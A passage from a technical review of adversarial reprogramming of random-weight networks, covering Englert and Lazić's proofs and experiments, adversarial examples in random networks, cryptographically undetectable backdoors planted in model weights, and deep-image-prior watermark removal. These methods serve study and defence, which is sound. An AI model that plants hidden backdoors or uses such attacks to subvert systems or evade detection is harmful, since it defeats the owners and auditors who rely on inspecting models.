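The texture problem always has a solution, because the reference image is one, but the reprogramming problem may have none. Texture synthesis also needs only one good image, while the attacker needs a single pattern that works for all 60,000 MNIST training digits, which leaves fewer than five adjustable numbers per digit. The pattern must then also work for digits that weren't used to optimise it.

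The measurements also differ, because a texture-maker can choose which layers to match, while the attacker must rely on ten scores from a random readout. DuTell and colleagues found that statistics that are good for making textures need not be good for telling them apart, which further weakens the parallel.

### The wide-network limit as support

Elsayed and colleagues also cited theoretical work showing that very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes, for which "training specific weights in intermediate layers is not necessary to perform tasks". This is correct, but performing a task with a Gaussian process still requires labelled examples. The prediction for a new input x is

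f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + v²I)⁻¹y.

K(x, xᵢ) is the covariance between the outputs for x and for example i. In the formula for α, K is the matrix of these covariances for all pairs of examples, y holds their labels, v² is the variance of the noise in those labels, and I is the identity matrix. The coefficients αᵢ contain everything the method has learned about the task. Calculating them is equivalent to fitting the readout of an infinitely wide random network. The theory therefore supports training a readout on random features, but a reprogrammer has to use a readout whose random weights are already fixed.

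The limit may help explain the failures. In a Gaussian process, similar inputs have similar outputs, and two digits in the same frame share more than 99% of their pixels. Suppose each label's score is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation between any two digits is 0.99. The part of the score specific to one digit then has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Among ten labels, the highest value of the part shared by all digits is on average 0.54 above the second highest, so the same label usually scores highest for every digit. This matches the two networks in the 2018 test that seem to have given the same answer throughout.

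A successful program would have to bring the ten labels close enough to a tie that the small differences between digits determine the result, and determine it correctly. The wide-network limit neither rules this out nor gives a reason to expect it. Elsewhere in their paper, Elsayed and colleagues mention a result that the number of different outputs along a path through input space can grow exponentially with network depth. This suggests that the outputs vary greatly, but not that one pattern will produce the right output for each of thousands of inputs.

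### Weight scale as an explanation

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that untrained networks might fail for a simple reason, such as badly scaled random weights. Neekhara and colleagues repeated the suggestion for text classifiers in 2018. Neither group tested it by rescaling the weights.

The failures could mean that no good program exists, or that one exists and the optimiser did not find it. Elsayed and colleagues said they could not tell which. In a plain ReLU network without biases, the scale of the weights does not affect which label scores highest, so bad scaling leaves any good programs in place and only makes them harder to find. For example, if the gradient of the first term in the loss is tiny, the penalty on W may outweigh it and push the program towards zero.

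The deeper ResNets did worse, which fits this explanation because errors of scale multiply from layer to layer. This result also fits the gradual loss of differences between inputs that Luther and Seung described, which can happen even when the scale is right.

The failures of Zheng and colleagues are harder to explain by small gradients alone, because their optimiser used only the sign of each gradient and so took steps of the same size however small the gradients were. A shrinking signal could still have caused trouble. They describe the weights only as random, but if they used PyTorch's default weights, which reduce the mean square of the signal to about a sixth at each layer, the amplitude of the image's signal would shrink roughly a thousand-fold over AlexNet's eight layers. The biases would not shrink with it, so they could dominate the scores and make them almost the same for every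 image.

Some experimenters now routinely correct the scale of random networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the random weights in its comparison layers but remeasures their batch normalisation mean and variance on real image patches. Englert and Lazić made a similar correction in 2022, replacing the default mean of 0 and variance of 1, and then reprogrammed random versions of six standard image classifiers.

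## Random networks that were reprogrammed: a proof and a corrected test

Englert and Lazić challenged the view that untrained networks resist reprogramming. They proved that suitable programs exist for a simple kind of random network, and they found programs for random versions of six standard image classifiers. They also proved that long training can make reprogramming fail.

### How a program can select units

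The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer and no biases. For an input x of d numbers, its output is

N(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x),

where j runs over k hidden units. The entries of each wⱼ are Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d, and each aⱼ is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The network sorts inputs into two categories according to the sign of N(x).

A network with four inputs and four units shows how the attack works. Writing r for the ReLU, let

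N(x) = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − r(x₃) + r(x₄).

The attacker wants a positive output for A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and a negative one for B = (−1, −1, 1, 1). Without a program, both outputs are 0. Adding the program (0, −1, 0, −1) turns the inputs into (1, 0, −1, −2) and (−1, −2, 1, 0), and the outputs become 1 and −1.

| Term | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(x₁), helpful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
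| −r(x₂), unhelpful | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −r(x₃), helpful | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| r(x₄), unhelpful | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A unit is helpful if it pushes the output in the direction the attacker wants. The first and second units both respond to A, but the first raises the output and the second lowers it. The program keeps the two unhelpful units switched off for both inputs and leaves the helpful ones unchanged.

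In a random network every unit reads every input number, so the attacker cannot switch off a unit by changing one number. Let φ be the pattern that distinguishes the two categories. Unit j is helpful if aⱼ(wⱼ · φ) is positive, which is true of about half the units. The program p has to satisfy

wⱼ · p = 0 for each helpful unit, and wⱼ · p = −√(d/q) for each of the q unhelpful ones.

These are k linear equations in d unknowns, which almost certainly have a solution if k is no greater than d. This is why the theorem requires the network to be no wider than its input. The attacker needs to know the weights and φ, but does not need gradient descent.

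### The task and the growth conditions

Englert and Lazić chose a task that loosely imitates black-and-white digits. The entries of φ are all the same size, but each can be positive or negative. Images in one category are noisy copies of φ, and those in the other are noisy copies of −φ. Each pixel independently has the wrong sign with probability ½ − τ, so if τ is 0.1, a pixel matches its category's pattern 60% of the time. Every image has length ρ, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

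The theorem treats k, ρ and 1/τ as powers of d. As d grows, the expected accuracy of the reprogrammed network comes arbitrarily close to 100% if

- ρ grows by a smaller power of d than d/√k does, and
- 1/τ grows by a smaller power of d than √k does.

The limit on ρ stops the image from switching the unhelpful units back on. An image gives each unit an input of typical size ρ/√d, while the program lowers the input to each unhelpful unit by about √(2d/k). The limit on 1/τ keeps the signal from being obscured by random variation between units. The helpful units produce a signal proportional to τ, and the variation between k units shifts it by an amount proportional to 1/√k. A wider network can therefore handle noisier images, but only if the images are weaker relative to the program.

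For example, if k grows as the square root of d, ρ must grow more slowly than d to the power ¾, and 1/τ more slowly than d to the power ¼. Englert and Lazić proved a similar theorem for categories that are round Gaussian clouds centred on two opposite points.

The guarantee is weak for networks of realistic size. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing an expected accuracy of 90% takes about 13,000 hidden units even if no pixel ever has the wrong sign, which leaves only two images to tell apart. If a quarter of the pixels have the wrong sign, it takes about 51,000. The input must also have at least as many numbers as the network has hidden units. Much smaller networks may work in practice, because the proof uses loose bounds.

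The reprogrammed network in the theorem also does something simple, since its helpful units together approximate φ · x, a weighted sum of the pixels. In the four-unit example, for inputs of 1 and −1, the output is exactly (x₁ − x₃)/2 with the program and (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2 without it. The program changes the weights of x₂ and x₄ to zero, which would be impossible in a linear network. But the result is still a linear rule, and a linear rule can solve this task. The program acts much like a mask that deletes whole units, the weaker of the two kinds of mask that Malach and colleagues compared.

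### Batch normalisation in an untrained network

The six image classifiers in the experiments all use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature map by a recorded mean and variance. Standard software sets the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 until training replaces them with measured values. With the initial values, the output equals the input, so an untrained network behaves as if it had no batch normalisation.

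Without it, the scale of the weights matters again. Englert and Lazić used the default random weights in Keras, a programming library. In most layers, these weights follow the older rule, which doesn't account for the ReLU. In a plain network with layers of equal width, this rule halves the mean square of the signal at each layer, so less than a trillionth of it would remain after 40 layers. This calculation does not apply directly to ResNets because they have residual connections.

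To correct the problem, Englert and Lazić passed 50 images of random noise through the network in a single batch. Each normalisation layer recorded the mean and variance of the values it received. The random weights did not change, and they then kept the whole network fixed while they searched for a program. Since the images were pure noise, the recorded means and variances contained no information about digits or photographs.

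Besides changing the scale, the correction subtracts the recorded mean, which removes much of what a feature map has in common across inputs. That shared part can be much larger than the differences between images. Either change could have made reprogramming easier, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

An attacker could not make this correction, because the recorded values are part of the network. The experiments therefore show what is possible if the network's owner has already set these values sensibly.

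### Two ways to combine a digit with a program

Englert and Lazić first used the method from 2018, which places a small digit in the centre of the program. They varied r, the width of the digit as a fraction of the width of the program. Their second method enlarges the digit to the full size of the program and blends the two:

v · I + (1 − v) · P,

where I is the digit, P is the program and v is the digit's share of the mixture. With v = 0.046, the digit is only faintly visible.

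They tried nine values of r and nine of v, with five new random networks for each combination of value and architecture. They trained each program with Adam for 20 passes through the 60,000 training digits. As in 2018, the first ten of the network's 1,000 labels stood for the ten digits.

They repeated the experiments with two harder collections in the same format, Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing and accessories) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). The table gives average accuracy on new images with blending at v = 0.046.

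| Random network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-101V2 | 90.9% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 90.2% | 74.1% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50V2 | 88.8% | 77.2% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-152V2 | 72.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |

These accuracies are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so random weights do not prevent reprogramming. The deepest network, ResNet-152V2, did worst on all three collections and was the least consistent on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the five draws. EfficientNet-B0 did better with a stronger digit. Its best averages were 95.1% on MNIST, 82.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 81.4% on KMNIST.

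Accuracy depended heavily on the balance between digit and program. The MNIST accuracies were between 10.2% and 13.2% with v at about 0.001, and ResNet-101V2's accuracy fell to 42.9% with v at 0.46. The theorem likewise requires the images to be weak relative to the program, and its bound on the network's output is largest at an intermediate image strength.

Some attacks failed completely. With large digits in the centre, ResNet-50 averaged only 0.2% on Fashion-MNIST. It could score far below 10% because 990 of its labels do not stand for any kind of clothing, and the program evidently failed to steer its answers towards the other ten. In some settings, the attack worked on some random draws and failed on others. For example, with r at 0.21, Inception-v3 averaged 50.7% on MNIST with a standard deviation of 35.7 points. Englert and Lazić noted this split but did not explain it.

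### Whether normalisation made the difference

The experiments differed from those of 2018 in several ways, and Englert and Lazić did not report results with the default normalisation values. The closest available comparison uses their results for small, centred digits. With r at 0.099, the digit takes up nearly the same share of the image's width as in 2018, when it was 28 pixels out of 299. Four architectures appear in both studies.

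| Random network | Centre, 2018 | Centre, corrected network | Blended, corrected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 93.3% | 77.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 17.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 10.3% | 33.6% | 72.0% |

Three of the four networks did much better than in 2018 even with the digit in the centre, which suggests that normalisation helped. The 50-layer network did worse, and luck is an unlikely explanation because its accuracy varied little between random draws, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Some other difference between the studies, such as the optimiser or the software, must also have affected the results.

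Blending then raised accuracy by another 12 to 38 points, so the headline figures depend on both the corrected network and the new way of combining images. Blending probably works better partly because the program covers the same area as the digit. Filters in the first layer then receive both at once, so the program can act like a change in their biases wherever the digit appears. When the digit sits in the centre instead, the filters over its middle receive no part of the program, so the digit and the program can interact there only in later layers.

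The search over nine values of v probably had a smaller effect. Englert and Lazić compared these values using test accuracy, which favours settings that scored well by chance. But the results do not depend on one exact value, since five of the six networks still scored between 86.4% and 89.8% at v = 0.021. A run with the default normalisation values and everything else unchanged would show how much the correction contributed.

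### Comparison with a linear classifier

High accuracy on MNIST does not require complex computation. A linear classifier has no hidden layers and scores each possible digit with a weighted sum of the 784 pixels. With weights fitted by logistic regression, it correctly classifies about 92% of MNIST test digits and about 84% of Fashion-MNIST images. None of the six random networks beat either figure at v = 0.046.

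These results are therefore weak evidence that random networks contain complex structure useful to an attacker. They do not show that the reprogrammed networks behaved like linear classifiers, which would require comparing their predictions with a linear classifier's on each image. EfficientNet-B0's 95.1% accuracy on MNIST is higher than a linear classifier usually achieves, so its random layers probably contributed something nonlinear.

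The results do show that an attacker can control a random network to a surprising degree. The attacker has only one pattern for all inputs, whereas a linear classifier has a separate weight for every combination of pixel and digit.

For an attacker who wants free computing power, though, reprogramming these networks for MNIST makes little sense, because classifying the digits directly would take less computation. The linear classifier needs 7,840 multiplications per digit, while blending a digit with a program for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image takes 150,528 additions before the network receives it.

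### How long training can prevent reprogramming

Englert and Lazić also showed that training can remove the variety that makes a random network reprogrammable. They considered the same kind of two-layer network, trained on data in which two examples have a positive inner product if they are in the same category and a zero or negative one otherwise. The training is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, continued forever.

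They proved that every hidden unit then either lines up with one of two directions, v₊ or v₋, or becomes negligible compared with the others. Each direction belongs to one category and is determined by the training examples closest to the boundary between the categories. Apart from its scale, the network ends up as

N(x) = ReLU(v₊ · x) − ReLU(v₋ · x).

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert had proved a similar result in 2021 under stricter assumptions, including very small starting weights.

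Suppose that v₊ = (1, 0) and v₋ = (0, 1), so that N(x) = r(x₁) − r(x₂). An attacker wants a positive output for (−1, 1) and a negative one for (1, −1). With the program (p₁, p₂), the first requires p₁ to exceed p₂ by more than 2, and the second requires p₂ to exceed p₁ by more than 2, so no program can achieve both. In a random network, by contrast, about half the units are helpful for any new task, because their directions and signs vary.

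The general result uses the same noisy patterns as the positive theorem. If c is the cosine of the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋, and c is negative, then the accuracy with any program is at most

½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ²c²).

With d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and c = −0.1, the limit is 57%. As d grows, the limit approaches 50%, the same as guessing, provided that 1/τ grows more slowly than √d and c stays away from zero.

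This defence is weaker than it appears, because it depends on the attacker fixing the meaning of the two output labels in advance. An attacker who knows the new task can choose the labels to suit it. In the example, swapping the labels solves the task without any program. The swap effectively makes c positive, so the theorem no longer sets a limit.

Englert and Lazić left an experimental test of this result to future work. The theorem covers two-layer networks, very well-separated data and endless training, so it does not imply that an ordinary image classifier becomes safe after long training. The ImageNet classifiers in the 2018 study had been trained extensively and were still easy to reprogram. Zheng and colleagues found one trained network that resisted reprogramming, an AlexNet trained on Chinese digits, but nobody has shown that it resisted for the reason given in the theorem.

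### Comparison with the texture failure

Random textures have a similar history. Two groups overturned a negative result from 2015 and attributed it to problems of scale. For both reprogramming and textures, the negative result reflected the set-up more than random weights in general, but the later researchers changed several things at once, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

For textures, the researchers could rescale the loss or change how much each layer contributed to it, and whoever is making the image controls both. But the correction for reprogramming altered the network itself. Subtracting a different mean from each feature map and dividing by a different standard deviation changes which label the network gives to an input. The later success therefore does not prove that the networks from 2018 had good programs that the optimiser missed, and some of them may have had none.

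A test used on language models could separate the effects of weight size and arrangement. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) randomly shuffles the weights within each layer of a trained transformer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. On retrieval and addition, the advantage of pretraining was highly sensitive to shuffling, so it did not come from the sizes alone. Reprogramming an image classifier with shuffled weights would show whether the attack benefits from learned filters or only from weights of a suitable size.

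### Reprogramming research since 2023

Englert and Lazić suggested testing random networks on harder tasks and including vision transformers. Most later research on reprogramming images has instead started from pretrained networks. According to *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), researchers first regarded reprogramming as a misuse of cloud services. Many now treat it as an efficient way to adapt a large model, often calling it "visual prompting".

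A random network is of little interest for that purpose. Li and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Instagram photographs, as well as CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) also uses CLIP and reports that features from weaker pretrained image networks separate the new categories less well. This suggests that good pretraining helps, but it does not show how an untrained network would perform.

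Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, developed a theory that links success to the quality of the original model. They considered Englert and Lazić's assumptions too restrictive to explain reprogramming in general. Their own theory assumes a very wide network and compares every pair of training examples by how similarly the two outputs respond to small changes in the adjustable parts. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting table and σ is a constant that limits overfitting, then the squared error on the training examples is at most

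σ/(σ + λ)

times the error from always answering zero. If λ is nine times σ, for example, at most a tenth of that error remains. Under further assumptions, Chung and colleagues showed that conditions which help the original model learn its own task also make λ larger.

Random networks may still succeed, because a small λ weakens the guarantee but the actual error may be low. The experiments used only trained source models of varying depth, and the results for one of the three architectures did not follow the prediction. The kind of input change also mattered. Chung and colleagues reached roughly 38% to 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they trained a full layer in front of the network, but only 7% to 16%, close to guessing, with a frame of adjustable pixels.

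Tests of untrained networks have continued mainly with transformers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* cites a 2025 finding by Wang and Lin that soft prompts can make random transformers memorise finite datasets. The paper's own proof, like Englert and Lazić's, finds the input by solving linear equations with random coefficients. For a task with m input numbers, each vector in the prompt must satisfy m + 2 equations. A solution almost certainly exists if the network's internal vectors have at least m + 2 entries.

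The number of prompt vectors needed depends on the task. If the inputs vary in D independent ways and the target function has no sudden jumps or infinitely steep slopes, the squared error shrinks roughly as n to the power −2/(2 + D) for a prompt of n vectors. Halving that error takes about 4 times as many vectors when D is 2 and about 64 times as many when D is 10. So the theorem guarantees that a prompt exists for a complicated task, but the prompt may be impractically long.

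Zhong and Andreas's random transformers are better evidence of useful computation than the MNIST results, because they solved problems that simpler methods, such as training only the readout, did not. They solved decimal addition perfectly, while a fully trained LSTM of the same width scored 53.0%. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained transformers do. But Zhong and Andreas had much more freedom than someone attacking an image classifier would have.

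A test on a more practical task shows why a simple comparison is essential. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) studied methods that use language models to predict quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and cases of illness. In one of these methods, they replaced GPT-2's pretrained weights with random ones, kept those frozen, and trained only the layers around the model. On all eight datasets, the average absolute error was at most 2.3% higher than with frozen pretrained weights, and on one it was slightly lower.

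Tan and colleagues also removed the language model altogether, and the errors were no higher than with the random version on any dataset. The trainable layers could do the forecasting without it, so the previous result does not show that a random language model is nearly as useful as a trained one.

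## Other ways an attacker could exploit random weights

An attacker may only want to change a network's answer for a single image, which is simpler than making it perform a new task. The attacker could also have supplied the random weights, or could use an untrained network as a tool against other systems. Only the last of these has much support from the experiments on image generation.

### Small changes that flip the output

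An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a network give a different answer. The attacker can choose a new change for each input, whereas a single adversarial program has to work for all of them.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give a short explanation of why random networks are vulnerable. Their network has one hidden layer of k units:

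f(x) = (1/√k) · Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x).

Its answer is the sign of f(x). Here ψ is the nonlinearity, each aⱼ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the entries of wⱼ are Gaussian random numbers with variance 1/d. The input x consists of d numbers of about 1 in size, so its length is √d. The argument has three steps:

1. The output is of order one. Each wⱼ · x is a random number with variance 1. Because the signs aⱼ are random, the sum of k terms grows only as √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels that growth. With ReLUs, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.71.
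2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a length of order one, for the same reason. With ReLUs, its length is about 0.71.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so the function is nearly linear there.

A step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign. This length is typically about 1, which is only about 1/√d of the input's norm.

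For a 256-by-256-pixel colour image, √d is 443, so the change is about 0.2% of the image's length. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, each typically changes by about 0.002, less than a third of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The direction matters, because a random change of the same length would typically alter the output by less than 0.002.

Other researchers have proved similar results for deeper networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) started this line of work. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then relaxed its conditions. All four papers concern networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer.

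| Paper | Networks covered | Relative size of the change | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the last | About 1/√d, apart from a logarithmic factor | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth, width less than exponential in d | About 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, no extreme differences in width | At most c · √(log(1/δ)/d), with probability 1 − δ | One gradient step |
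| Montanari and Wu | Almost any common nonlinearity, no upper limit on width | Tends to zero as d grows | One gradient step |

The constant c in Bartlett and colleagues' bound can grow exponentially with depth. Montanari and Wu's result also covers Gaussian processes, so making a random network wider does not protect it.

### Geometry instead of features

These results hold even if the network contains no useful features. Bartlett and colleagues attribute them to near-linearity, and a random linear function, which has no hidden units, has the same weakness. If w is a random unit vector and x has length √d, then w · x typically has magnitude about 1, so moving x by about 1 along w is enough to change the sign of w · x. But a linear network cannot be reprogrammed, so vulnerability to small changes is poor evidence that reprogramming will work.

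Bubeck and colleagues note that in a ReLU network, a single direction, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, can replace the gradient for every input. By their formulas, a step of length 1 along it raises the output by about 0.5, whatever the input. An attacker can subtract this pattern to flip positive outputs or add it to flip negative ones. Because the pattern moves every output the same way, it makes one answer more common but doesn't make the network sort inputs by a new rule.

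Adversarial programs are much larger than the small changes the theorems cover. In Englert and Lazić's best shared setting, the program was about 20 times as large as the digit. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the function may be far more complicated over distances comparable to the length of the input than it is nearby. Reprogramming depends on this large-scale behaviour, which the theorems do not describe.

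Image generation and adversarial examples both require a network that responds to differences between inputs. Bartlett and colleagues proved that random ReLU networks can compute an almost constant function if their depth grows as a power of d. Such a network has no adversarial examples, and inverting its output would also be hopeless. The photographs that He, Wang and Hopcroft recovered from a random VGG-19 show that its convolutional layers still responded to differences between inputs. Their result is therefore relevant, but a network can respond to its input without containing anything specific to images.

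### Convolutional networks

The early proofs did not cover convolutional networks. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples also exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, with no upper limit on width.

The proof uses the set of inputs made by rotating x, with the numbers at each position treated as coordinates. The argument is simplest for a nonlinearity with ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), such as tanh. Negating the input then negates the output, so half of the rotated inputs give positive outputs and half give negative ones. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to the boundary between two such halves. Only the first layer has to be random in this version, and the later layers can have any weights. The result therefore depends much more on the geometry of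 the input space than on what the network computes.

The distance in Daniely's theorem depends mainly on the number of channels at each position, which is only 3 for a colour photograph, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for ordinary pictures. The proof also gives no way to find the adversarial examples.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step flips the output of a random convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. For most inputs, the relative size of the step is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the input. This is essentially the smallest change possible, since even a random linear function usually requires a change of that order.

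Their theorem requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes the ReLU, although they expect a similar result to hold for it. It also requires that the number of channels not increase too much from one layer to the next. VGG-19 uses ReLUs, and its first layer turns 3 colour channels into 64 feature maps, which may be too large an increase. So the theory now includes convolution but does not yet cover standard image classifiers.

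An attacker would gain little by flipping an untrained classifier's answers, because those answers are arbitrary. The theorems matter mainly because they may explain why trained networks are vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even handwritten digits, and scaled each image to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent flipped the answer by moving the image a few units. This roughly matches the theory for random networks, but Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

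### Backdoors in weights that look random

An attacker may also have planted structure in random weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering an application.

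Their main result about random weights concerns random Fourier features, an established method that trains only the readout. The model's answer is the sign of

Σᵢ uᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where the weights gᵢ are Gaussian, the numbers bᵢ are uniform between 0 and 1, and training sets the readout weights uᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with access to every weight and all the training data. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The supplier can follow the training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers.

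The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. The second is that the readout never gives a valid input a score too close to zero. If the second assumption holds only for some inputs, the guarantee still applies to those inputs.

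For any ε > 0, the supplier can design the key to change at most about d^ε of an input's d numbers, which is 10 when d = 10,000 and ε = ¼. The secrecy guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not show that a model of any particular size is safe from detection.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof that a backdoor can be hidden in a simple classifier with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The backdoor can turn negative answers into positive ones, but not the reverse. Its secrecy depends on the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can detect a sufficiently small, fully interconnected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

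### Chance and design

Ordinary adversarial examples arise by chance, and anyone who knows the weights can look for them with gradient descent. Using a planted backdoor requires a secret key, and honestly drawn weights come with no key. This requirement distinguishes backdoors from ordinary adversarial examples more clearly than the size of the change to the input does. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the planted change as far smaller than a natural one, about d^ε compared with √d, but √d is an upper limit for classifiers in general. In the networks of Bubeck and colleagues, a change of length about 1 is enough to produce an ordinary adversarial example.

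The images a model generates, however good, are not evidence of whether its weights contain a backdoor. If textures made with random Fourier features looked measurably different when the weights contained a backdoor, then making and comparing textures would be an efficient way to detect it, which the theorem rules out under its assumptions.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in random features would survive if all the network's weights were then trained, as they are in most networks. Using the backdoor can also reveal it, because anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can alter other inputs in the same way.

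Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small models in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. In their main test, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%, and none of six statistical checks found a significant difference between them. The same checks found no difference between two clean models, which suggests that the checks raise few false alarms but doesn't show that they could catch a real backdoor. Collins and colleagues also warn that their models may be too small for the cryptographic assumption to be meaningful.

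The real key changed 87% of the model's answers, but a random fake key also changed 49%. The model's answers were evidently unstable under arbitrary changes like these, so the test provides little evidence about backdoors in a model that is otherwise robust.

Later papers go beyond random-feature models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern convolutional networks and transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports backdoors in deep networks that even an algorithm with unlimited computing power could not detect.

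### Defences that do not rely on detection

A client can prevent tampering with the random numbers by providing them itself or by requiring proof that the supplier drew them honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works best when the client needs only computing power. It is harder to arrange when the client also depends on the supplier's expertise.

Another defence is to average the model's outputs over many noisy copies of each input. Let h̃ be the averaged model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. For any two inputs,

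|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − y‖.

A change of length σ/40 can therefore move the output by at most about 0.1, whatever the supplier has hidden in the model. The noise can also make the output less accurate. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d. More noise protects against larger changes but allows more error. A supplier who knows σ in advance can plant a backdoor that uses a change too large for the noise to protect against.

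In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed further ways to weaken or remove backdoors without finding them. Their methods do not need the model's weights, but require the correct answers to have certain mathematical properties. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines when defence is possible, assuming the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to hide how their functions work.

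### The untrained generator as the attacker's tool

Attackers can also exploit the deep image prior, which restores a picture by fitting an untrained generator to it. *A Baseline Method for Removing Invisible Image Watermarks using Deep Image Prior* (2025) uses it to remove hidden signals that can identify where an image came from. The prior can also help disguise adversarial examples. The changes in these images often look like fine-grained noise, but *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) uses the generator to make the changes resemble natural image content.

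The evidence from image generation is directly relevant to these uses, because they exploit the architecture's bias toward natural-looking images. But the random network belongs to the attacker, who can adjust all its weights, and the target can be a trained classifier or a watermark detector with no random weights. A successful attack therefore doesn't show whether a victim's untrained network would be vulnerable.

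Defenders can use the same preference to clean suspicious images before passing them to a classifier. *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors* (2020) applies the deep image prior this way to protect deepfake detectors, and *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) builds a more general defence on it.

These defences have the usual problem of deciding when to stop. According to *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy* (2022), the later steps bring back the adversarial change along with the fine detail. A defender who stops early may lose detail the classifier needs.

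How well this works should depend on what the adversarial change looks like. Montanari and Wu showed that the gradient of a random fully connected network is close to Gaussian noise, which a convolutional generator is slow to fit. Stopping the fit early should therefore remove much of a change made by following that gradient. A change designed to look like natural image content would probably survive, because the generator would fit it along with the rest of the image.
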